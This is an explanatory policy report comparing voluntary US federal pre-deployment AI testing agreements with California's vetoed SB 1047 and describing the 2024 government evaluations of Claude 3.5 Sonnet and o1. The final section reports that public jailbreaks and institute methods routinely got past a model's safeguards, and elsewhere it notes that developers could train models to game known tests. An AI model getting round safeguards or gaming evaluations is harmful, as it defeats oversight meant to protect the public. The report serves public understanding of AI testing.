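# Voluntary federal pre-deployment testing agreements and the mandatory safety duties of California's SB 1047

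## The federal testing institute, the California bill and the events of August 2024

In the last week of August 2024, the federal government and California's legislature took steps, within a day of each other, towards pre-deployment testing, the testing of AI models before their public release. The federal government announced voluntary agreements under which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, would give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before release. The institute had no power to regulate the companies. California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have placed binding safety duties on the companies that train the largest models and let the state's Attorney General sue companies that violated them. The governor vetoed the bill a month later, so its duties never took effect.

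The federal testing agreements and SB 1047 both concerned frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Both arose from the worry that such a model might help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Whether a developer could have easily worked under both depends on the kind of body the institute was and the kind of law California had written.

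### A standards agency and its new institute

The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. NIST describes itself as a "non-regulatory federal agency", founded in 1901, with a mission to promote American industry by advancing measurement science, standards and technology. IEEE's *NIST*, a profile from the engineers' professional association, says the agency does not regulate industries or force them to follow standards.

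NIST develops and publishes measurement methods, and those with power over a company, such as a large customer or a legislature, may then require it to use them. For example, NIST (2023) described the agency's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 as a voluntary resource, and an organisation that ignores it breaks no law. An agency of this kind can find that a model does badly on a test, but it cannot order the developer to withhold the model or fine a developer that refuses to submit one.

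Two acts of the Biden administration led to the institute. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the text of those commitments. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming, in which staff and outsiders deliberately try to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities. The promises about particular models covered only generative models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and anything else then on the market. The companies intended the commitments to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The text doesn't specify whose regulations would count, so a state law like SB 1047 could arguably have ended some of the promises.

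The voluntary commitments were weak on enforcement. The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that the administration had not said how it would hold the companies to account. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine identified one indirect means of enforcement in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023): a company that breaks a public pledge might violate the Federal Trade Commission's rules against deceptive practices. The number of signatories still grew, reaching 15 by the autumn of 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

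The other act was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies that a later president can revoke, and President Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025. The order gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for evaluating and red-teaming powerful models. Two days after the signing, the government announced the US AI Safety Institute at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit. NIST presented the institute as part of its response to the order.

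The order did place one compulsory demand on industry, a reporting requirement under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make demands on industry for national defence. The Commerce Department was to require companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations to report their training plans, the security of their models' weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and the results of red-teaming. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security was in charge of this requirement, although the institute had the technical staff to test models. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, said in an interview on 31 July 2024, published as CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), that the bureau had not yet finalised its rules.

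Kelly described the institute's work as testing, guidance and research, and treated its lack of regulatory power as an advantage in a fast-changing field. Its draft guidance on preventing the misuse of models, then five days old, contained seven objectives and 21 recommended practices, none of them mandatory. The interviewer, Gregory Allen, suggested that a bank's chief technology officer could still read the guidance and ask an AI supplier to show that it followed the practices, and Kelly agreed. Such pressure works where customers care about the risk. It is a less convincing safeguard against harm to people who never bought anything from the developer, which describes most of the catastrophes that worried California's legislators.

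Congress had not established the institute by statute either. On 29 July 2024 the Federation of American Scientists (2024) announced a letter from 50 groups asking the Senate Commerce Committee to support doing so. Without a statute, the Commerce Department could rename or redirect the institute on its own authority, and in June 2025 it turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A year later the House Science Committee (2026) was working on a draft bill to establish the center by statute, with an optional study of what additional authority it should have.

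### Why California wrote a bill of its own

The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Congress had enacted no broad regulatory authority over the development or use of AI. Members had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025. States had begun to pass their own AI laws.

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. His office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* said the bill aimed to set "clear, predictable, common-sense safety standards" for developers of the largest systems. The office argued that California had to act because Congress was paralysed and the future of Biden's executive order was in doubt,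 a concern that proved justified within a year. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in machine learning, endorsed the bill. It also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

Wiener's office presented SB 1047 as a complement to the federal effort. Its press release came out on the day NIST launched the institute's consortium, a group of companies, universities and civil-society organisations that would help develop tests and guidance. The office said the bill would carry the consortium's work forward in California and help write its best practices into statute. Although this was a sponsor's description of a first draft, it shows that Wiener intended from the start for federal experts to work out good practice and for state law to make developers follow it.

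### Which models and which harms

The bill's duties, which included a written safety plan, testing and annual audits, applied only to "covered models". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic) at a cost above $100 million. The developer was to reasonably assess the cost using average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model by exposing it to additional data, could produce a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Anyone who did fine-tuning on that scale also counted as a developer and had the same duties.

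Because a model had to meet both the computing test and the cost test, cheaper computing would have raised, year by year, the number of operations a developer could run before the bill applied. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations cost $100 million, so the two main thresholds coincide. If the price then halved, 10^26 operations would cost only $50 million, and a developer could run up to 2 × 10^26 before the bill applied. From 2027 California's Government Operations Agency (GovOps) was to reset the numbers of operations by regulation, but it could not have corrected this drift, because the bill set the dollar amounts and adjusted them only for inflation.

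The bill's threshold of 10^26 operations matched the one in Biden's executive order, and its definition of a computing cluster also used the order's numbers. Unlike the bill, the order had no cost test and set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The institute had no fixed threshold. Kelly told CSIS that it looked for substantial increases in capability, which smaller models were also showing, and that most models on the market had used up to about 10^25 operations. In the summer of 2024, the institute could therefore take an interest in models that SB 1047 would not have covered.

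What the bill tried to prevent was "critical harm", a harm that a covered model, or a copy or modified version of one, caused or materially enabled. The California Legislature listed four kinds:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
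- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, meaning a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The definition sets no numerical threshold for "mass casualties", but it clearly excludes most everyday complaints about AI, such as biased hiring tools or defamatory chatbots.

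The bill also excluded three kinds of harm. The first was harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other public sources, so a developer would not have been in breach because its model repeated a chemistry textbook. The second was harm caused by a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to that software's ability to do the damage. The third was harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had neither caused nor materially enabled. Arguments in court would probably have focused on the word "materially", which the bill does not define.

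### From introduction to veto

The bill and the institute developed in parallel during 2024. The California dates and votes below come mainly from Bustamante's *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (2024), and the February federal dates from Husch Blackwell's *NIST Introduces the Leaders of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024).

| Date in 2024 | California | Federal government |
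|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces SB 1047 | Commerce Department names Kelly as director |
| 8 February | Wiener's office publicises the bill | Commerce Department announces the consortium |
| 21 May | Senate passes the bill, 32 to 1 | Institute publishes its strategic vision |
| 26 July | | Institute publishes draft guidance on misuse |
| 15 August | Wiener amends the bill | |
| 28 August | Assembly passes the amended bill, 48 to 16 | |
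| 29 August | Senate passes the amended bill, 30 to 9 | NIST announces the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 29 September | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes the bill | |

The August amendments followed advice from industry. Bustamante reports that Wiener removed a proposed state body, the Frontier Model Division, and the penalty for perjury. The final text instead provided for a nine-member Board of Frontier Models within GovOps, and GovOps would need the board's approval for its regulations. Because the amendments changed the bill after the Senate passed it in May, the Senate had to vote again to agree to the new text.

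On the day of the Senate's second vote, NIST published *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. OpenAI and Anthropic had each signed a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of how the parties intend to cooperate, which courts do not normally enforce. Each memorandum set a framework for the institute's access to major new models before and after release. NIST presented the agreements as building on the executive order and the voluntary commitments, and did not mention California. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) described the agreements and the "controversial" California bill as parts of one growing push to deal with catastrophic risks. Neither account suggests a causal link between the agreements and the vote.

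Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting mainly that it singled out models by size and ignored how people used them, but states continued to pass laws on frontier developers. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a successor by the same senator, which has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027.

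### Complement, duplicate, conflict

A voluntary federal agreement and a mandatory state law that reach the same companies can relate to each other in three ways.

Voluntary and mandatory measures can complement each other. SB 1047, for example, would have required developers to consider the federal testing institute's guidance, which would have given a purely advisory document some legal weight.

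The federal agreements and SB 1047 would have duplicated each other where a developer had to do much the same work twice, which takes extra time and money but breaks no rule. A company might have given the institute a model to test for weapons risk and still have owed California its own assessment of the same risk.

A federal testing agreement and SB 1047 would conflict if a developer could not comply with one without breaking the other. For example, a federal contract might have barred a company from showing test records to outsiders, while SB 1047 entitled an independent auditor to see them. The bill's requirements did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract.

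## The terms of the federal agreements and how they have changed

The federal agreements remain largely secret, unlike SB 1047, whose full text is available. Public information about the 2024 memoranda comes from NIST's short announcement and a few remarks to journalists, and the government has since renegotiated the terms without publishing them. Outsiders therefore cannot easily establish exactly what OpenAI and Anthropic promised, although later events have answered some of the questions critics asked in 2024.

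### What the 2024 memoranda provided

NIST announced that access to major new models would continue after their release. This is useful because developers keep updating a model after launch and users keep finding ways around its safeguards. The parties would also jointly research how to evaluate a model's capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the two companies, working closely with the UK AI Safety Institute.

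The US and British AI safety institutes were already working together. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported that the two institutes had their own memorandum. The British institute had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with the US institute. FedScoop also judged that the new agreements went deeper than the voluntary commitments of 2023. Those commitments promised outside testing in general terms, whereas the new agreements gave a specific government body access to the models.

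The announcement did not define a "major" model or set a minimum testing period. It also did not mention any duty to fix problems the institute found, or to hold back a release until the institute had finished testing.

NIST would not release the memoranda. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* quoted a spokesperson citing "commercial sensitivities." That is a fair reason to withhold an unannounced model's release date or the technical details of how the institute would connect to it, but a weaker reason to withhold how either party could end the agreement. NIST could have published redacted versions, as SB 1047 would have required developers to do with their safety and security protocols.

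The best-known criticism of this secrecy came from Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a libertarian think tank. Ball told GZERO Media (2024) that outsiders did not know what level of access the government was getting, or whether it could ask a company to delay a release. The level of access matters because a tester who can only type questions into the finished product learns less than one who receives a version without safeguards. Ball also argued that private arrangements between the government and the makers of a transformative technology were no way to make law in America.

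Ball worried that this agreement might give officials a power no legislature had approved, whereas most critics of voluntary agreements complain that they are too weak. In the same article, Brian Albrecht, chief economist at the International Center for Law & Economics, called the companies' cooperation a standard response to expected regulation and said it was always hard to know how voluntary such arrangements were.

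NIST does not appear to have published either memorandum since. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), a briefing for members of Congress, still described the agreements by quoting the 2024 announcement. It added that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

### Signing, withholding and leaving

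In August 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI were also training large models, but they were not required to seek one. SB 1047 would have applied to any developer that met its thresholds, whether or not the developer wanted to take part. A voluntary scheme is likely to attract companies that already take testing seriously, so the developers that stay out may be the ones that most need an outside check.

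As far as the public terms show, a company faced only slight consequences for withholding a model. If OpenAI had decided that a new model was not "major" and released it without telling the institute, the institute could not have fined it and probably could not have sued. It could only have complained, privately or publicly, or stopped cooperating and lost the access it wanted. The Federal Trade Commission's rules against deceptive practices would have been harder to apply here than to the public pledges of 2023, because the public has never seen the text of the promise.

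The companies had little protection, because the Commerce Department could change the institute's purpose, staff or terms of cooperation without a vote in Congress. A company could presumably withdraw from its agreement. How much notice either side had to give is not public.

NIST sometimes uses a more formal instrument, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announced one with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for secure computation across organisations. A federal statute governs CRADAs and covers matters such as who owns the resulting inventions. A CRADA might have settled more of the terms in advance, though it too binds only those who choose to sign.

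### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

NIST had said that the memoranda built on an order by President Biden. President Trump revoked that order, but cooperation with the two companies continued. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the institute would become CAISI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

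The statement also set out new duties for CAISI, which would be industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing and joint research. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also assess rival countries' AI systems, look for backdoors in them, and argue against foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome to American technology.

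Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie's statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the new body as continuing the institute's core mission. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition.

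Both descriptions fit part of the evidence. Later in 2025, NIST reported that CAISI and the British institute had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find security problems in the companies' systems, and that both companies had described improvements they made as a result. The 2024 announcement had promised this kind of joint work and feedback. But the new remit was narrower, concentrating on national security, while the memoranda had dealt with capabilities and safety risks across a range of areas.

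The narrower remit still overlapped with SB 1047's list of critical harms, since both included weapons and cyberattacks. The clearest difference is that SB 1047 expressly covered a model that does serious damage while acting with little human oversight. Lutnick's statement did not mention that case, although the words "such as" left CAISI some room to include it.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with three more companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, under which CAISI would evaluate models before and after public release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.

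The announcement partly answered Ball's question about access. NIST said that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators can examine national-security risks thoroughly. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. If a tester asks a finished product for help with a weapon and it refuses, the test shows that the refusal worked that time, but gives little idea of what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards or stole the weights. Although NIST said developers frequently provide versions with fewer safeguards, it did not mention any right to insist on them.

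The agreements also support testing in classified environments, whereas the June 2025 remit mentioned only unclassified evaluations. Some questions about nuclear weapons or military hacking are secret, so testers cannot put them to a model on a company's ordinary computers. Classified testing makes the examination more thorough, but fewer people can check the results. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and a group of government experts, the TRAINS Taskforce, regularly provides feedback.

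NIST also disclosed that the government had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's policy programme. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson described the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing" and based on updated memoranda. Neither NIST nor the spokesperson explained what had changed. Because both the old and new texts are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies took on more duties or fewer.

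Axios noted that Chris Fall had recently become CAISI's director after officials reportedly pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who had led it for four days.

### Executive Order 14409

Within a month the White House had begun a second arrangement, with different agencies in charge. In May, The Information reported that officials had briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies on a draft order under which developers would share models up to 90 days before release. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but rejected the draft a few hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, raised concerns. Trump signed a reduced version in private on 2 June.

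That version is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409. Section 3 gave three agencies 60 days to carry out two tasks. They were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and codes, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They were to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". They were also to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer do the following:

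- ask the government whether a model under development was above the threshold;
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, whose early access was meant to help protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. If a developer planned to release a model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government's access could begin as early as 1 September. The order sets a maximum period but no minimum, so offering three days would also be within its terms.

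The secret threshold departs further from California's approach. A developer could work out from its own computing records and costs whether SB 1047 covered its model, whereas under the order it has to ask, and the director of the NSA decides. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objected that the same official sets the standard and applies it, and that no outside expert could catch an error. The order also contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Liu proposed that NIST publish such criteria, and that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on the developers for money, assess the models independently.

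The order covers fewer risks than the earlier agreements because its benchmarks concern only cyber capabilities. It does not mention biological or chemical weapons, which were in CAISI's 2025 remit and in SB 1047. It also does not mention CAISI, and the three agencies only had to consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director.

Soon after the signing, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI would keep testing models, but it might no longer be free to publish its findings. On 26 June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing. Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the officials to let CAISI publish where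 possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's published work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models.

It is also debatable how voluntary the new arrangement was. Section 3 states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) accepted that the order was voluntary in form but stressed how much institutional machinery it created. Section 5 also preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them within ten days.

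Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in the non-profit's lawsuit seeking government documents, alleges that on 12 June the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a directive under export-control rules that officials had never before used to control access to an AI model. According to the complaint, Anthropic suspended public access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide within ninety minutes, selected trusted partners got Mythos 5 back first, and the bureau lifted all the controls on 30 June. The Congressional Research Service confirms the central allegation, that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

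In the same month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

These events largely answer Ball's question about delays. The government can ask for one whether or not the memoranda mention it, and a developer that has just seen a competitor's models go offline has good reason to agree. The power to stop a release came from export-control law and the White House's general influence, and a company would have been subject to both even without signing a memorandum. Neither intervention appears to have relied on the testing agreements.

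### The unpublished framework

On 3 August 2026 a White House official told reporters that the administration had completed the voluntary framework by its deadline. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework itself was unclassified, but the official declined to release it, saying the administration was not going to "broadcast" unclassified things to everyone. The administration also did not disclose when companies would begin to use the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

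There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well on them, and a detailed list of dangerous abilities might interest an attacker. These reasons don't apply to the procedure, such as who takes part, how long a review lasts and what happens when the government objects. Protect Democracy accepted this distinction in its 7 August request under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that gives the public access to federal records. It asked for the framework's text, the participants, the terms and the legal authority, but not the classified benchmarks and thresholds.

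Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, after the agencies had failed to produce the documents. It argued in its complaint that companies and independent evaluators were developing new safety measures without knowing whether these matched, duplicated or conflicted with the undisclosed federal requirements. The same problem affects state legislators and any comparison between federal and state expectations. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists Josh Becker, a California state senator, among those who gave declarations supporting the lawsuit.

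The lawsuit has produced little so far. In mid-September the government released 132 pages that were almost entirely blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides agreed that month on producing documents, but at the end of October the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was still not public three months after its completion.

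### The dispute over British testing

The 2024 announcement named the British institute, later called the AI Security Institute, as a partner. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted the explanation "Because they're American companies". Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relayed a report that the administration wanted to secure American systems before companies shared new models with partners abroad.

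According to a Politico report cited in Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), the companies did not object, and Anthropic limited the institute's access to its new Claude Mythos 5.1. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the journalist Ross Kelly (2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the British testers.

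The administration then lifted the restriction after a little over two weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). There is no sign that anyone formally amended an agreement to impose or lift the restriction. Under a law like SB 1047, a developer relying on British tests as evidence of reasonable care would have had to find another tester at short notice.

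### Flexibility and reliance

The federal arrangements of 2024 and 2026 differ on most of the points that outsiders can check.

| | Memoranda of August 2024 | Agreements of May 2026 | Framework under Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal side | US AI Safety Institute | CAISI, with evaluators from other agencies | Treasury, NSA and the cybersecurity agency |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI; earlier partnerships renegotiated | Undisclosed |
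| Models | "Major new models" | No public threshold | Above a classified threshold |
| Access | Before and after release | Before and after release, often with reduced safeguards | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Risks | Capabilities and safety, over a range of areas | National security | Cyber capabilities |
| Public record | NIST's summary | NIST's summary | The order, but not the framework |

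One argument for the voluntary approach is that it adapted quickly. In less than two years, the number of companies with testing agreements grew from two to five, and the testers gained support for work in classified settings, without an act of Congress. NIST says the agreements are deliberately flexible because the technology changes so fast. SB 1047's dollar thresholds would have been much harder to change. Companies may also be franker with a body that cannot punish them. A developer would probably hesitate to hand over a model without safeguards if the recipient could use the results in a lawsuit against it. The cooperation also continued after the order that NIST had said it built on was revoked, the testing body was renamed and a new president took office, whereas California's governor vetoed SB 1047.

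A working relationship between the government and a few companies survived, but its terms kept changing. The risks it covered narrowed from safety in general to national security, and in the newest framework to hacking. If a state legislature had left biological risk to the federal testers in 2024, it would have found in June 2026 that the new order did not address that risk, and that the position of the one federal body that did was uncertain.

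Coverage improved, but participation remained voluntary. In late June 2026 the White House was pressing Meta to submit its models for review, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026). Meta later joined five other companies in signing a broader White House accord on AI, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The Congressional Research Service warned that the order's voluntary structure would leave gaps if a major developer declined to take part, if the criteria for covered models were too narrow, or if the reviews were too short. The public cannot tell whether any of these problems has occurred, because the thresholds are classified and the list of participants is undisclosed.

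Openness has the worst record of the three, and it declined as the programme grew. NIST summarised what the companies had agreed to in 2024, but in 2026 the White House refused to release a completed framework that had wider consequences. Flexibility does not require this much secrecy, since an agency can revise a published procedure as often as it likes. The federal arrangements have given the government useful information about unreleased models, but they have not given other companies, courts or state legislatures terms they could rely on.

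## What the federal testers examined, found and could do about it

More is publicly known about two of the early tests than about the agreements behind them. In late 2024 the US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both models are now obsolete, so their scores are of little use for judging current systems. But the evaluations are still the best public evidence of how much government testers could learn about a model in the short time before its release.

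### How an evaluation worked

Anthropic gave the two institutes a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* says the access lasted for a "limited period" but does not give its length. The institutes, each running its own tests, examined the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and how well its safeguards held up against people trying to get around them.

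The two institutes, US AISI and UK AISI, say in their technical report that they first ran draft tests on a separate set of practice tasks and read the results by hand. They then corrected any prompts or software that had limited the model's performance before running the full tests. Without these corrections, a model that failed a task because of a broken tool would look less dangerous than it is.

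In many tests the model worked as an agent, which means it could take actions as well as answer questions. The testers' software sent the model a task and a list of tools, turned the model's reply into a command, ran the command on an isolated virtual computer and sent back the result. This repeated until the model finished the task or ran out of steps. The tools included a Python interpreter, so a model asked about a DNA sequence could write a short program to analyse it.

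The testers used three models already on the market for comparison: the earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. If a new model does no better than one the public has had for months, its release probably adds little to the risk the test measures. For the biology questions, the testers also had scores from experts with PhD-level training.

The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024, and NIST published the results on 19 November. OpenAI also had the findings on o1 before releasing it on 5 December, and NIST published those results on 18 December. In both cases, customers and the public could read the results only once the model was in use.

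### What the testers found in 2024

The table below gives the main numerical results. Most appear in the Sonnet summary and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The scores on beginners' hacking tasks come from the two technical reports, the second of which is by US AISI and UK AISI (2024).

| Test | Tester | Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
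| Hacking, 40 public challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, beginner level | UK | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level | UK | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The hacking score was the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. The British institute defined an apprentice as someone with one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience. In the machine-learning test, 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant the greatest improvement that humans had achieved. The summary in the o1 technical report gives o1 a score of 46% on the apprentice tasks, but the detailed results and NIST's page both give 36%.

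Most of the differences are too small to mean much. On the 40 public challenges, Sonnet solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14. The British apprentice set had 14 tasks in October, so Sonnet's lead of 36% to 29% was also just one task. In the December exercise, when the set had 13 tasks, the same Sonnet model scored 46%. NIST warned that smaller differences might fall within the margin of error.

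o1's clearest advance was on the public hacking challenges. It solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved. But the challenges came from competitions for human teams, and no model, including o1, solved one that had taken the first successful team more than 75 minutes.

In biology, the US institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks. With software tools, Sonnet did slightly better than the human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. It roughly matched them on tables of data and did clearly worse on laboratory protocols, molecular cloning and scientific figures. According to NIST, o1 performed about as well as the best comparison models and also scored higher with tools.

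A legitimate researcher and a weapon-maker would both need the skills that these questions measure. But the US institute did not test Sonnet's knowledge of biological weapons, which is closer to what worried California's legislators. It listed such tests as future work. The British institute withheld its own biology findings for both models. There are good reasons to withhold some results of this kind, but doing so leaves the public with the least information about one of the gravest risks.

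The safeguard tests produced the most worrying results. The US institute tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse, and most worked against the version of Sonnet's safeguards it tested. The British institute, which also used its own methods, could routinely get past the safeguards. Both said this was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems. NIST added that developers have other ways to prevent misuse, so the results alone could not establish the model's risk. The published o1 evaluation did not include a safeguard test.

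Anthropic released Sonnet after receiving these findings, and the testers had no say in that decision. NIST's summary mentions no delay or change to the safeguards in response, and the same is true of o1. The companies may still have taken the findings into account. Sonnet's weakness was common across the industry, and its abilities were close to those of models already on sale, so Anthropic could reasonably have decided that releasing it would change little.

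### The limits of a short test

US AISI and UK AISI warned readers not to take their results as a sign that any system was "safe or appropriate for release". They had tested a few abilities at one point in time, and judging the size of a risk requires other information, such as who is likely to misuse a model and what other obstacles they would face. SB 1047 would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so developers would have had to make the judgement that the institutes declined to make.

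Short access limited all of the testing. The institutes expected that users, with much more time, would find ways to improve Sonnet's performance and would get around its safeguards more thoroughly than the testers had. Longer access would also have let the testers try more designs for the software that runs a model as an agent, which can matter a great deal because the software determines what tools the model has and how it recovers from mistakes.

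The problem was worse with o1. US AISI and UK AISI received an early version that had trouble using tools and formatting its answers and lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release. The testers adapted their software to help the model recover from errors, but they warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. UK AISI said it could not estimate the upper limit of o1's hacking abilities in the time it had. The US tests may also have stopped too early, because they allowed each attempt 100 messages and o1 went on solving challenges at message counts where the other models had mostly levelled off.

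The testers' limited spending also tended to make the models look less capable than they were. They spent far less on running the models than it would have cost to pay people to do the tasks. A determined attacker might spend more, try more often and build better tools. Underestimating a model is an awkward error in a safety test. The testers partly offset it by tuning their software to the Claude models, so that they would be less likely to miss a real advance in the new Sonnet.

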